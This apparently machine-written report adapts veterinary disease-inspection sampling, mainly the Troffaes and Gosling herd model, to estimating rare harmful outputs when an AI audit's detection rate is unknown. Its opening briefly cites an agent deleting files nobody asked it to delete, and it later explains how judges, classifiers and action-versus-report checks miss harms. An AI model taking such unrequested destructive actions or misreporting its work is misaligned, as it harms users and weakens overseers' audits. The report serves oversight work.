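# Sampling AI outputs for rare harms when the audit's detection rate is unknown: what import inspection of animals can teach

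## Looking for something rare with a test that can miss it

Audit sampling means inspecting part of a large collection to infer what the rest contains. People who oversee AI systems use it to look for harmful outputs, such as an answer that helps someone build a weapon or a log showing that an agent deleted files nobody asked it to delete. Such outputs are usually rare, nobody has time to read everything, and reviewers sometimes miss a harmful output even when they read it. Veterinarians have worked on a very similar problem for decades.

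Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, consider a herd at a border, with 250 animals in their numerical example. The animals travel with health papers, so few of them, if any, should carry an exotic disease. Testing costs money, so officials test only some of the animals. If no test comes back positive, they let the herd through.

Suppose a company's chatbot held a million conversations last month. Reviewers read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. The company wants to know what this implies about the other 997,000. No published work seems to apply the herd calculation to this case, so this report has to argue the comparison from the two literatures separately.

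The same terms apply to AI audits and animal inspections. The harm rate (r) is the share of all outputs that are harmful, or the probability that an animal in the herd is infected. The sample size (m) is the number of outputs inspected or animals tested. The detection rate (p) is the probability that the audit recognises a harmful output when it inspects one, which veterinarians call the sensitivity of a test. Specificity (q) is the probability that the audit passes a harmless output. A flag is an unconfirmed positive result, and a clean audit is one that finds no harmful output in its sample.

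Somebody has to check an audit's flags before they count as findings, because even a highly specific audit can raise false ones. Suppose all 3,000 conversations are harmless and the audit has a specificity of 0.999. It will raise about three false flags on average, and the chance that it raises none is only 5% (calculated here). An audit can therefore count as clean even if it raised several flags, provided that every one turned out to be a false alarm.

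### The bound for a perfect test

Assume for the moment that the reviewers never miss anything and never raise a false alarm. If the harm rate is r, a conversation drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − r, and m independent draws are all harmless with probability (1 − r)^m. The higher the harm rate, the less likely a clean audit becomes. The conventional way to turn this into a bound is to look for the harm rate at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

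(1 − r)^m = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives m × ln(1 − r) = −2.996. For small r, ln(1 − r) is very nearly −r, so r ≈ 3/m.

This is the "rule of three". Surgeons know it from *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, in which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to doctors faced with reports of zero complications. They gave it for samples of more than 30 and credited the formula to Hanley. With 3,000 clean draws, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same limit requires about 4,600 clean draws.

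The 95% means that if the true harm rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, an audit of this size would find no harms at most one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that conclusion would also require an assumption about how likely different harm rates were before the audit.

With this bound, the company still cannot rule out almost 1,000 harmful conversations in a month of a million. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the month would contain 100 harmful conversations, and an audit of 3,000 would miss all of them 74% of the time by chance alone (calculated here). A tighter bound needs a proportionally larger sample, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 sampled conversations with no harm found.

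All of this depends on the draws being random. Martin, Meek and Willeberg (1987) write in *Veterinary Epidemiology* that without formal random selection, the confidence one can have in the result is unknown, at least quantitatively. One of their examples is the inspection of pigs at slaughter. If a disease kills most of the pigs that catch it, the pigs that reach the slaughterhouse will look healthy however badly the farm is affected. An AI auditor who reads only conversations that ended normally, or only those from a quiet weekday, could miss harms for a similar reason.

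Reviewers might also save effort by picking 100 users at random and reading 30 conversations from each. Conversations by the same user tend to resemble one another, so these 3,000 carry less information than 3,000 drawn individually. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the standard correction, the design effect, as 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number taken from each group and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike the members of a group are. For non-communicable diseases, ρ typically runs from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, the design effect here would be 2.45, which makes the 3,000 conversations worth about 1,220 independent ones and loosens the bound to roughly 1 in 400 (calculated here). The veterinary range does not indicate what ρ would be for harmful AI outputs.

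The other assumption, that reviewers never miss a harmful output, is the one veterinary statisticians spent some twenty years learning to do without.

### How veterinary surveys came to allow for misses

A survey to show "freedom from disease" cannot literally show it. As Martin and colleagues point out, being certain that a disease is absent requires testing almost every animal. What makes sampling worthwhile is that infections spread, so an infected herd rarely holds just one case. In herds with bovine tuberculosis, for instance, available data might put the infected share at between 5 and 10%. The veterinarian can therefore pick a target rate, which is the rate that the survey should detect with a stated confidence, and choose a sample large enough to detect it. (Veterinarians call it the design prevalence.)

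In 1982 Cannon and Roe published a field manual on livestock surveys with a formula for the job, which Martin and colleagues reproduce. In the notation used above, with N for the size of the herd, D for the number of diseased animals it would hold at the target rate, and a for the confidence, the formula is:

m = [1 − (1 − a)^(1/D)] × [N − (D − 1)/2]

If at least 10 pigs in a herd of 1,000 would have the disease whenever it was present, a veterinarian must sample 258 to be 95% confident of including a diseased one. The rule of three gives 300. The required sample is smaller because the herd is finite, so each healthy pig tested leaves a slightly higher share of diseased pigs among those remaining. At the same target rate of 1%, a herd of 10,000 requires a sample of 294, close to the rule of three's figure, and a herd of 100 requires 95.

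The formula has no term for a diseased pig that tests negative, which was a normal omission at the time. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, observed that most surveys until then had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population, or both, and that these assumptions were "virtually always invalid". Their own formula gives the exact probability of detecting diseased animals with an imperfect test in a finite population. It was awkward to compute, so they supplied an approximation and a computer program, FreeCalc. Their method also allows for false positives. As Stevenson explains, it gives the analyst a cut-point, the largest number of positive results that would still support the claim that the disease is rarer than the target rate.

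Cannon came back to the problem in 2001 with a simpler formula, which the US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) now uses for its sample-size tables:

m = [1 − (1 − a)^(1/D)] × [N − (pD − 1)/2] / p

If p is 1, this reduces to the 1982 formula. A lower p requires a larger sample. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, last updated in February 2026, works through an example with a target rate of 10% and a test that detects 86% of infected animals. The required sample is 33 animals, compared with 29 for a perfect test in the table that Martin and colleagues printed. It stays at 33 whether the unit has 1,000 animals or 100,000. In large populations, the chance of detection depends on the number of animals tested and hardly at all on the percentage tested.

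People still often choose sample sizes by percentage. In *Evaluation of Sample Testing Scheme for Designated Aquatic Animals*, Pak (2012) examined South Korean import checks on live fish and concluded that testing 4 to 8% of a consignment could often pass infected groups as clean. Raising the test's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.99 cut the risk that a group that had tested negative contained an undetected infected fish to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

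Two remarks by APHIS apply directly to AI. The detection rate in the formula is for the whole process, including how staff collect, handle and ship the specimen and interpret the result, so a laboratory's figure for the assay alone is too high. Repeating tests to remove false positives brings specificity close to perfect but lowers the detection rate, because each extra confirmation is another chance to lose a true positive.

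Later work dropped the assumption that p is known exactly. Johnson, Su and colleagues (2004) replaced fixed values for sensitivity and specificity with probability distributions, and Green (2025), in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, does the same in a tool first built for students. Green warns that calculations with fixed values may not be conservative enough, because uncertainty about the test will probably increase the required sample size. Both approaches still need some earlier evidence, or at least a belief, about how the test performs.

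Finland, Ireland, Northern Ireland and Norway must survey wild animals every year for the fox tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis*, which can cause a fatal liver disease in people, to keep their special rules for dogs entering their territory. European law requires these surveys to use a target rate of no more than 1% and a confidence of at least 95%. In the latest review for the European Food Safety Authority, *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026*, Rusinà and Zancanaro (2026) found that all four had met the requirements and that none had recorded a positive sample.

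The reviewers set the detection rate deliberately low, at 0.78. They take the sensitivities reported in the literature for the tests in use, discard the bottom fifth, and use the lowest value left. In a large population, a perfect test would need 299 foxes, while a test with a detection rate of 0.78 needs 383 (calculated here). Ireland tested 398 in 2021, and the *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2022* gives the resulting confidence as 0.956. It describes the Irish sample, which came from hunting and wildlife research, as really a convenience sample, but accepts it as adequate for wildlife. By the standard of Martin and colleagues, reporting the confidence to three decimal places overstates its precision.

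Norway has measured its own detection rate. Each year its laboratory adds known numbers of tapeworm eggs, or a whole worm, to faeces or water and runs the usual test. Between 2015 and 2025 the test detected 44 of 58 samples with five eggs (76%), 109 of 123 with ten eggs (89%) and 75 of 81 with a whole worm (93%). So even this well-studied test's detection rate depends on how much tapeworm material the sample contains.

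### How people audit AI outputs, and why the detection rate is missing

AI auditors have three main tools. People can read transcripts, which is slow and expensive but handles context best. Model judges are language models that read a transcript and a written policy and return a verdict, at a small fraction of the cost of a human reader. Automatic checks are cheaper still, and include lists of forbidden words, small classifiers trained on labelled examples, and scripts that compare what an agent reported doing with the files it changed.

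Auditors often chain these together, and the APHIS point about the entire process then applies. In an invented example, a classifier flags 90% of the harmful outputs in a sample, a model judge recognises 80% of those, and a human reader confirms 90% of the ones the judge recognises. Together, the three stages detect only about 65% of the harmful outputs (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9).

Auditors who publish how many outputs they inspected and how many they flagged seldom publish a detection rate, partly because measuring one takes so much reading. They can count false alarms by rereading the few outputs they flagged, but to count missed harms they have to reread the outputs that passed. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a detection rate of 80%, about 1 in 5,000 passed outputs is a missed harm, so finding ten would mean reading about 50,000 outputs (calculated here). The auditors would also have to read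 them more accurately than they did the first time.

Measuring a detection rate also requires cases where the right answer is known. A laboratory can create one by putting a tapeworm egg in a sample, but the right answer can be less certain for AI outputs. Whether medical advice is harmful may depend on who asked for it, and two careful readers of the same policy can disagree. Developers do test judges and classifiers on collections of labelled examples, but the resulting detection rate applies to real traffic only if the harms there resemble those in the collection.

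Smith, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance Analysis and Sample Size Explorer (SASSE)*, note that laboratories have often optimised their tests for livestock, and that the sensitivity of the same tests in wild species is often unknown. AI auditors usually have the same problem, because their judge was tuned on older examples and a new model's failures may look different.

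## The herd-inspection model and what it leaves unquantified

The sample-size formulas above start from a target rate and a confidence level chosen in advance. They leave out costs, so they can't be used to judge whether another hundred tests would be worth the money. In *Robust Inspection for Invasive Species with a Limited Budget*, Moffitt, Stranlund and colleagues (2006) raised this objection to American border inspections for invasive species, which aimed for a required probability of detection without considering economics. They wanted to choose the number of inspections by weighing costs, even though the probability of an invasion was unknown.

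Moffitt, Stranlund and Osteen (2008) developed the idea for shipping containers in *Robust detection protocols for uncertain introductions of invasive species*. In their model, an unknown number of items carry a pest, and inspectors check some of the items. The aim is to keep down the combined cost of inspections and expected losses from pests that get through. A working paper, *Securing the Border from Invasives* (2009), applied the approach to fruit and vegetables arriving at US ports.

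These models assume that inspectors make no mistakes. In 2006, Moffitt and colleagues treated misses and false alarms as negligible and said a later model could include them. According to Troffaes and Gosling, the 2008 paper also assumes perfect tests, considers between 250 and 2,500 items, and includes no cost for destroying a shipment.

To adapt the model to livestock, Troffaes and Gosling added a detection rate, a specificity, and the cost of destroying the herd after a positive test. They also replaced the unknown number of infected animals with an unknown probability that any one animal is infected, partly because working with the number directly had led to "a rather tricky optimisation problem".

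### The chance that an infected herd passes

In the model, border officials decide only how many animals to test. If any animal tests positive, they destroy the whole herd without a second test. Otherwise, they let the herd through. The table gives the notation and the values in the paper's example. Costs are in "utiles", units of utility that can be read as money.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
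|---|---|---|
| n | Animals in the herd | 250 |
| m | Animals tested | To be chosen |
| d | Infected animals in the herd | Unknown |
| r | Probability that an animal is infected | Unknown |
| p | Detection rate | 0.9999 |
| q | Specificity | 0.999 |
| c(m) | Cost of testing m animals | 1,000 − 2,000m + 1,000m² |
| t | Cost of destroying the herd | 100,000 (400 per animal) |
| a | Cost of an outbreak | 10,000,000 |

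An infected herd can pass because the sample contains none of its infected animals, or because the sample contains some and the test misses them. The calculation takes these in turn. If officials draw the sample at random, the probability that it contains exactly z infected animals is

Pr(z | d) = C(d, z) × C(n − d, m − z) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m animals from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which applies when nobody puts a drawn animal back. Suppose 5 animals in the herd of 250 are infected and officials test 10. The sample contains no infected animal 81.4% of the time, exactly one 17.2% of the time, and two or more 1.4% of the time (calculated here).

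The second step is the test itself. An infected animal tests negative with probability 1 − p and a healthy one with probability q, so a sample with z infected animals comes back entirely negative with probability (1 − p)^z × q^(m − z). Multiplying the two steps together and adding up over every possible z gives the probability that the herd passes:

Pr(pass | d) = Σ Pr(z | d) × (1 − p)^z × q^(m − z)

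At the example's values, the herd with 5 infected animals passes about 81% of the time. The test hardly ever fails at p = 0.9999, so almost all of these passes are due to chance in which animals are sampled.

False alarms matter too. If officials tested all 250 animals in every healthy herd, 22% of those herds would be killed because of at least one false positive. In an AI audit, by contrast, somebody can check a flag before acting on it.

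### From probabilities to an expected loss

For a known number of infected animals, the expected loss has three parts:

loss = c(m) + t × Pr(destroy | d) + a(d) × Pr(pass | d)

The outbreak cost a(d) is zero if no animal is infected and 10 million otherwise. Letting in one infected animal therefore costs as much as letting in fifty.

Nobody knows d, so Troffaes and Gosling average this loss over all possible values of d, assuming that each animal is infected with probability r regardless of the others. In the paper this is a sum over d with another sum over z inside it. The double sum simplifies to a formula that fits in a spreadsheet cell (derived here):

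L = c(m) + t(1 − A) + a(A − B)

A = [q(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]^m

B = q^m × (1 − r)^n

A is the probability that the herd passes, which requires all m tested animals to test negative. An animal tests negative either because it is healthy and the test is right, with probability q(1 − r), or because it is infected and the test is wrong, with probability (1 − p)r. B is the probability that all n animals in the herd are healthy and all m tests are negative. A − B is therefore the probability that an infected herd passes.

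In one of the paper's results, the sample is 10, the infection probability is 0.001479 (about 1 in 676), and the expected loss is 3.0 million. With these inputs, A is 0.9755 and B is 0.6838. Testing costs 81,000, the expected cost of destroying herds is about 2,450, and the expected cost of outbreaks is about 2,916,600. The total is 3.00 million, as in the paper. The formula also reproduces the paper's expected losses of 0.5 million for 2 tests at r = 0.000207 and 4.0 million for 13 tests at r = 0.002163.

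At this infection probability, 31% of herds contain at least one infected animal, and the expected outbreak cost without testing is 3.09 million. Ten tests lower that cost by only about 176,000, or 6%. About 31,000 of that reduction comes from infected herds that happen to be destroyed because of false alarms, rather than from detecting disease (calculated here).

### A testing cost that keeps samples small

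The testing cost for m tests, 1,000 − 2,000m + 1,000m², equals 1,000(m − 1)². So the first test is free, the second costs 1,000, the third 3,000 and the tenth 17,000. Eleven tests cost 100,000 in total, as much as destroying the herd. Testing all 250 animals would cost 62 million, more than six times the cost of the outbreak the tests are meant to prevent.

The formula also gives a cost of 1,000 for testing no animals, which is more than the cost it gives for testing one. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Troffaes and Gosling gave the formula only for samples of at least one animal.

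This cost function comes from the 2008 container study. The 2006 chapter by Moffitt and colleagues uses a similar one, in which m inspections cost 1,000 + 100m² − 100m dollars, for a port that receives 1,000 vessels a year. The port's $5 million inspection budget would pay for 224 inspections, but the method selects only 68. Those 68 would cost about $457,000 by the chapter's formula (calculated here), although its text gives about $5 million. Moffitt and colleagues caution against attributing the low number of inspections to the cost curve alone, because the decision-maker's aversion to risk also contributes.

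In the herd example, the best sample size depends mostly on the cost curve. If each test cost a flat 1,000, with everything else as before and r at 0.001479, the sample with the lowest expected loss would jump from 10 animals to all 250, and the loss would fall from 3.00 million to about 0.30 million (calculated here). The small samples in the paper are therefore of little use in deciding how many animals a real border post should test.

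The model also leaves out the option of destroying the herd without testing it, at a cost of 100,000. On the example's figures, this is cheaper than any amount of testing whenever r is above about 1 in 25,000 (calculated here), which includes every infection probability for which the paper plots the expected loss. Governments do not do this, presumably because destroying every imported herd would end the trade, whose value the 100,000 does not include. Troffaes and Gosling themselves call the model simplistic. They built it to illustrate how methods for making decisions under uncertainty differ, so its numbers are not suitable as advice to customs officers.

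### The uncertainties the model sets aside

Troffaes and Gosling are fairly sure of only three inputs: herd size, the cost of testing and the cost of destroying the herd. They discuss the others in some detail, then assume values for most of them.

The cost of an outbreak is very uncertain. The cited figures are more than £5 billion of public spending on BSE, or "mad cow disease", and £2.6 billion for the British government in the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak. The cost depends on how long an infected animal circulates before anyone confirms the disease, how quickly the government reacts, how many farms are affected and whether people can catch it. It includes payments for slaughtered animals, tracing, disinfection and administration. Major outbreaks are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from.

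Experts are also unsure what exotic diseases will cost. In *Quantifying Experts’ Uncertainty About the Future Cost of Exotic Diseases*, Gosling, Hart and colleagues (2012) describe helping government veterinarians and economists put numbers on their uncertainty about the average annual cost of several diseases. The costs were severely uncertain even for a familiar disease such as foot-and-mouth. Much of the overall uncertainty came from the possibility of a disease nobody had yet identified, which could cost anywhere from £0.5 billion to £6 billion.

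The example's 10 million utiles is a placeholder, and the best sample size depends on it. If one utile is one pound, the foot-and-mouth outbreak cost 260 times as much. Putting £2.6 billion into the formula at r = 0.001479 raises the best sample from 10 animals to all 250, even with the steep testing cost (calculated here). In their 2006 chapter, Moffitt and colleagues showed by algebra a related result, that their method can improve on simply spending the inspection budget only if a failure does not cost vastly more than inspecting nearly everything.

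New diseases make the infection probability hard to estimate from past records. Bluetongue, a viral disease of sheep and cattle, had seemed extremely unlikely in some European countries until a few years before Troffaes and Gosling's paper. When the paper was written, people there expected an outbreak every couple of years. The detection rate, p, should also be less certain for a new disease, since nobody can measure how well a test detects a disease that has not appeared yet. The paper covers "known or unknown" diseases but uses a detection rate of 0.9999 for all of them. Inspectors may therefore be most likely to miss the diseases whose outbreak costs are hardest to predict.

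Part of an inspection consists of an official looking for lesions and odd behaviour. Officials also vary in experience and competence, but the model uses a single value of p for all of them.

The remaining assumption is that infections are independent of one another. Infections do spread within a herd, but Troffaes and Gosling describe independence as a worst case. They support this by comparing it with the opposite extreme, in which one infected animal immediately infects the entire herd. Either every animal would then be infected or none would, so testing a single animal would be enough.

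With r still at 0.001479, only 0.15% of herds contain any infection under instant contagion, compared with 31% under independence. One free test then reduces the expected loss to about 250 utiles, compared with 3.00 million (calculated here). Most diseases fall somewhere between these two cases, so the model probably overstates the loss at any given r.

Similarity within the herd helps the border official, who only needs to know whether that one herd contains any infection. This is consistent with the design effect, where similarity hurts because the auditor has to draw conclusions about users outside the sample.

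The worst-case claim holds if infections cluster within herds or occur independently, but it fails if they are spread more evenly than chance. If no herd ever held more than one infected animal, the same r would put an infection in 37% of herds instead of 31% (calculated here). The claim also covers only how infections are distributed among herds. The term (1 − p)^z separately assumes that the test's misses are independent, so that missing two infected animals in the sample is much less likely than missing one. If a new strain does not react to the test at all, that assumption fails, and a heavily infected herd passes as easily as a lightly infected one.

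After this survey, Troffaes and Gosling model only one uncertainty, the number of infected animals, which they express through r. They consider it the main one and follow Moffitt and colleagues and many others in focusing on it. They write that a serious study of all the uncertainties together would be "extremely interesting" but beyond the paper's aim of comparing Bayesian statistics, info-gap analysis and imprecise probability on one simple problem.

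### Fixing the detection rate at 0.9999

A detection rate of 0.9999 means that the test misses one in 10,000 infected animals. In the conference version, Troffaes and Gosling called this value and the specificity of 0.999 reasonable because "things would be really bad if they were any lower". In the journal version, they describe values this high as unrealistic in general.

They do cite two very accurate tests. The makers of an antibody test for a viral arthritis in goats claim that its sensitivity and specificity both exceed 99.5%, and researchers have estimated near-perfect values for a genetic test for fish parasites. But a test with a sensitivity of exactly 99.5% still misses one infected animal in 200, which is fifty times the miss rate in the example.

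Troffaes and Gosling also expect p to be higher than q at a border, because a government would rather occasionally destroy a healthy herd than admit a disease. They say test developers usually aim for high specificity instead, which lowers sensitivity.

The skin test for tuberculosis in cattle is widely used but can miss many infected animals. *Epidemic modelling of bovine tuberculosis in cattle herds and badgers in Ireland* (2020) uses a sensitivity of 56.85%, the midpoint of an earlier estimate of 52.9 to 60.8%. Ireland compensates by testing every herd each year and requiring a herd under restrictions to pass two consecutive tests, about 60 days apart, before the restrictions end. Slaughterhouses provide another check, and by one estimate they have detected 27 to 46% of newly infected herds in recent years. In the model of Troffaes and Gosling, the border official tests only once and there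 is no further check.

The next table shows how much the assumed p affects the results by putting the Irish figure into the herd example, with r at 0.001479. It gives the sample with the lowest expected loss under the paper's testing cost and under a flat cost of 1,000 per animal (all calculated here).

| Cost of testing | Detection rate | Best sample | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000(m − 1)² | 0.9999 | 10 | 3.00 million |
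| 1,000(m − 1)² | 0.5685 | 7 | 3.05 million |
| 1,000 per animal | 0.9999 | 250 | 0.30 million |
| 1,000 per animal | 0.5685 | 250 | 1.22 million |

With the paper's steep testing cost, replacing an almost perfect test with one that misses more than two in five infected animals raises the expected loss by less than 2%. Officials test so few animals that most infections get through in untested animals, so the quality of the test matters little. With the flat cost, the same change quadruples the expected loss. Fixing p was therefore harmless for the paper's purpose, but only because testing is so expensive in its example.

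The effect of p on the chance of passing also grows with the sample size. If officials test 10 animals from the earlier herd with 5 infected animals, the herd passes 81% of the time with the better test and 88% with the worse one. If they test 100, it passes 7% and 25% of the time, respectively (calculated here). An AI auditor who cheaply reads thousands of outputs is closer to the second case, so assuming too high a detection rate would cause a larger error in the estimated chance of passing.

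The table also shows the best sample shrinking from 10 to 7 as the test gets worse. Cannon's formula requires more tests when the detection rate is lower, because the confidence is fixed in advance and officials have to make up for the misses. The loss model has no required confidence, and a worse test gives less protection for the same money, so officials should run fewer tests. An auditor who followed the same logic would inspect fewer outputs when the judge model is poor, which makes sense only if the costs in the loss model are right.

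Other models of surveillance and inspection also allow for imperfect detection. Davidovitch, Stoklosa and colleagues (2009), in *Info-gap theory and robust design of surveillance for invasive species*, planned surveillance for Barrow Island, off the coast of Western Australia, and treated the efficiency of each part of the surveillance system as one of the uncertain quantities that experts had to estimate. Epanchin-Niell and Haight (2017), in *Optimal Inspection of Imports to Prevent Invasive Pest Introduction*, modelled how to spread a limited inspection budget over many different consignments of the more than one billion live plants that the United States imports every year. Their model includes inspection error.

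## Choosing a sample size without a probability for the infection rate

Anyone with the loss formula and a value for r can find the best sample size in a spreadsheet, but border officials have only the formula. Troffaes and Gosling therefore solve the herd example in three ways, which require officials to supply, respectively, a probability distribution for r, a loss they can tolerate, and a range that r lies in.

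### A probability distribution for r

In a Bayesian analysis, officials express their beliefs about r as a probability distribution, called a prior. They average the expected loss over the prior and choose the sample size that minimizes it. Troffaes and Gosling use Beta distributions, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1, and vary the mean while keeping the standard deviation at 0.001.

| Prior mean of r | Weight of the prior, in animals | Best sample | Expected loss |
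|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 199 | 2 | 0.316 million |
| 0.0004 | 399 | 3 | 0.738 million |
| 0.0008 | 798 | 6 | 1.567 million |
| 0.0016 | 1,596 | 10 | 3.002 million |

The weights come from a common reading of a Beta prior as a record of imaginary earlier tests. A prior with a mean of 0.0016 is roughly equivalent to testing 1,596 animals and finding 2.6 infected. A prior with a mean of 0.0002 is roughly equivalent to testing 199 animals and finding 0.04 infected. When the standard deviation is kept fixed, the optimistic prior therefore has the least evidence behind it.

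It also gives that prior an odd shape, with about 73% of its probability on values of r below one in a million and the rest extending to values well above the mean (calculated here). An official who expects about 1 animal in 5,000 to be infected probably does not mean that. The shape also affects the result. With two tests, the expected loss is 0.316 million under this prior, but 0.484 million if r is exactly 0.0002 (calculated here).

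Troffaes and Gosling note that the probability of a large loss is very sensitive to the choice of prior. With ten tests and a prior mean of 0.0016, the chance of an outbreak rises from 21% to 30% as the weight of the prior increases from 200 animals to 3,200. With the weight fixed at 1,600, the chance rises from 4% to 49% as the mean increases from 0.0002 to 0.0032. So the mean matters much more than the weight, but officials have little to base a mean on for a new disease.

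### A loss that officials can tolerate

Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap analysis for people who cannot supply a probability distribution. His *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) describes the aim as finding out how wrong a model can be while the outcome is still guaranteed to be acceptable. The analyst starts with a best estimate of the unknown quantity, surrounds it with wider and wider ranges, and states a requirement, such as a maximum cost. The robustness of an option is the width of the widest range over which it always meets the requirement, and the analyst chooses the most robust option.

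For the herd, Troffaes and Gosling start at r = 0 and let the range grow upwards to some value h. The requirement is that the expected loss L(m|r) stays within a limit, Lc. The robustness of testing m animals is then:

ĥ(m, Lc) = the largest h such that L(m|r) ≤ Lc for every r from 0 to h

For small values of r, the expected loss rises with r, so only the largest r in the range needs checking. If the limit on expected loss is 3 million, testing ten animals is the most robust choice, keeping the loss within the limit for any r up to 0.001479.

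Testing ten animals is only slightly better than testing one. A single free test meets the same requirement for any r up to 0.001435, so the 81,000 utiles spent on ten tests raise that maximum by about 3% (calculated here). Both samples meet the requirement if r is below 0.001435, and both fail if r is just above 0.001479.

Robustness can be much more expensive when several quantities are uncertain. Liu, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Info-gap theory to determine cost-effective eradication of invasive species*, studied the cost of eradicating the Asian house gecko from Australia's Barrow Island. They made best estimates of 43 parameters, including the probability of detecting the geckos, and let all of them be wrong by up to the same percentage. In one scenario, the best estimates gave a cost of AU$41 million, but a budget that would still be sufficient with errors of up to 10% was AU$410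 million. The AU$41 million figure has a robustness of zero because it holds only if the estimates are right or wrong in a favourable direction.

### Keeping every undominated sample size

Officials may be willing to say that the infection rate r lies between 0 and h, but not which values in that range are more likely. Under the theory of imprecise probability, they would then consider every probability distribution over that range. One sample size dominates another if its expected loss is lower under all of these distributions. Since they include distributions concentrated on any single value, this means its loss must be lower at every r from 0 to h. Officials discard the dominated sizes and keep the rest, which are called "maximal".

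Being undominated is a weaker requirement than having the best worst case, which is the minimax criterion. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the two using six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 either way. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected gain could be as low as 2.28. The minimax rule selects the bet that always pays 2.35, because every other bet has a lower minimum expected gain.

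Four of the six bets are undominated, including the safe bet. For every probability of heads, some other bet has a higher expected gain than the safe bet's 2.35, but no single bet does better across the entire range. Troffaes points out that the set of undominated options gets smaller as beliefs become more precise. The minimax rule usually yields a single option even when people know nothing, so its answer doesn't show how little they know.

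The next table gives Troffaes and Gosling's results for the herd. For each loss limit, it lists the info-gap choice and the highest r at which that choice keeps the loss within the limit. The last column lists the sample sizes that are undominated if r can be anywhere from 0 to that value.

| Loss limit | Info-gap sample | Highest r covered | Undominated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.000207 | 1 to 2 |
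| 1.0 million | 4 | 0.000426 | 1 to 4 |
| 1.5 million | 5 | 0.000661 | 1 to 5 |
| 2.0 million | 6 | 0.000912 | 1 to 6 |
| 2.5 million | 8 | 0.001184 | 1 to 8 |
| 3.0 million | 10 | 0.001479 | 1 to 10 |
| 3.5 million | 11 | 0.001803 | 1 to 11 |
| 4.0 million | 13 | 0.002163 | 1 to 13 |

If r can be as high as 0.001479, the largest undominated sample is ten animals, because an eleventh test costs more than it saves even at that rate. The eleventh test costs 19,000 and reduces the other expected costs by about 17,100, whereas the tenth costs 17,000 and reduces them by about 17,140 (calculated here). Testing no animals is dominated only because the cost formula makes it more expensive than testing one.

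Each sample size from 1 to 10 has the lowest expected loss at some r within the range (calculated here). Officials therefore cannot rule out any of these sizes without making a further judgement, but they must choose one. If they want the lowest worst-case expected loss, they test ten animals.

Officials could also look at regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) develops rules for people who can keep only a limited number of options, comparing the options they keep with the ones they give up. If officials keep a single sample size and minimise their largest possible regret, they test five animals. They then do at most about 21,000 utiles worse than with the best sample size for the true r (calculated here).

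In this example, the expected loss depends almost entirely on r and very little on the choice of method. At r = 0.001479, testing one animal instead of ten raises the expected loss by about 75,000 utiles, or 2.5% (calculated here).

### Why the info-gap sample tops the undominated list

In every row of the table, the info-gap sample is also the largest undominated one. Troffaes and Gosling suspected this was more than a coincidence and proved a general result connecting the methods.

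Info-gap analysis sets a maximum loss and finds the option that stays within it over the widest range of infection rates. The minimax rule sets the range and finds the option with the lowest worst loss. Usually, both answers can be read from the same curve of worst loss against range. For example, ten tests keep the loss within 3 million for r up to 0.001479, and no other sample size has a worst loss that low over that range.

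To state this precisely, let W(k, h) be the highest expected loss of option k under any distribution in the set for range h. The sets must be nested, so that a wider range includes every distribution that a narrower one does. Let W*(h) be the lowest value of W(k, h) among all the options. The robustness of option k is

ĥ(k, Lc) = max{h : W(k, h) ≤ Lc}

The theorem has two conditions:

- W*(h) = Lc, which means that the limit equals the best achievable worst loss at h.
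- The right derivative of W* at h is positive, which means that this loss starts to rise as soon as the range grows beyond h.

If both hold, the options with the greatest ĥ(k, Lc) are exactly the options with the lowest W(k, h).

Under these conditions, at least one option keeps its worst loss within the limit, Lc, at every range up to h, and none does at any wider range. The most robust options are therefore those that stay within the limit at h. Since Lc is also the lowest worst loss available at h, these are the minimax options.

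Troffaes and Gosling give a counterexample for each condition. Suppose option A's worst loss is h up to h = 1 and 3 + h beyond that, and option B's worst loss is 1 higher at every h. If the limit on loss is 3, both options exceed it as soon as h passes 1, so they have the same robustness and info-gap analysis ranks them equally, even though A's worst loss is always lower. The theorem does not apply because the best worst loss jumps from 1 to 4 and never equals 3. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would agree with minimax here.

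Minimax does worse than info-gap analysis when the loss is flat. Suppose the worst loss is zero up to h = 1 for option A and up to h = 2 for option B, and each loss rises after that. At h = 1, minimax does not separate the options because both worst losses are zero. With the acceptable loss set at zero, info-gap analysis favours B, which remains free of loss over twice the range. Troffaes and Gosling think a reasonable person would prefer the info-gap answer here.

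A minimax option cannot be dominated, because any option that beat it under every distribution would have a lower worst loss. It remains undominated when the range grows, because a rival would then have to beat it under more distributions. So if W* keeps rising from 0 to h, every info-gap choice found between 0 and h is undominated at h.

For the herd, gradually raising the limit to 3 million gives every sample size from 1 to 10, which is the whole undominated set. In other problems, an info-gap analysis may find only some of the undominated options. Troffaes and Gosling still recommend it for quickly seeing roughly how many there are, and for showing officials how uncertainty trades off against cost.

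### Is info-gap analysis a worst-case method?

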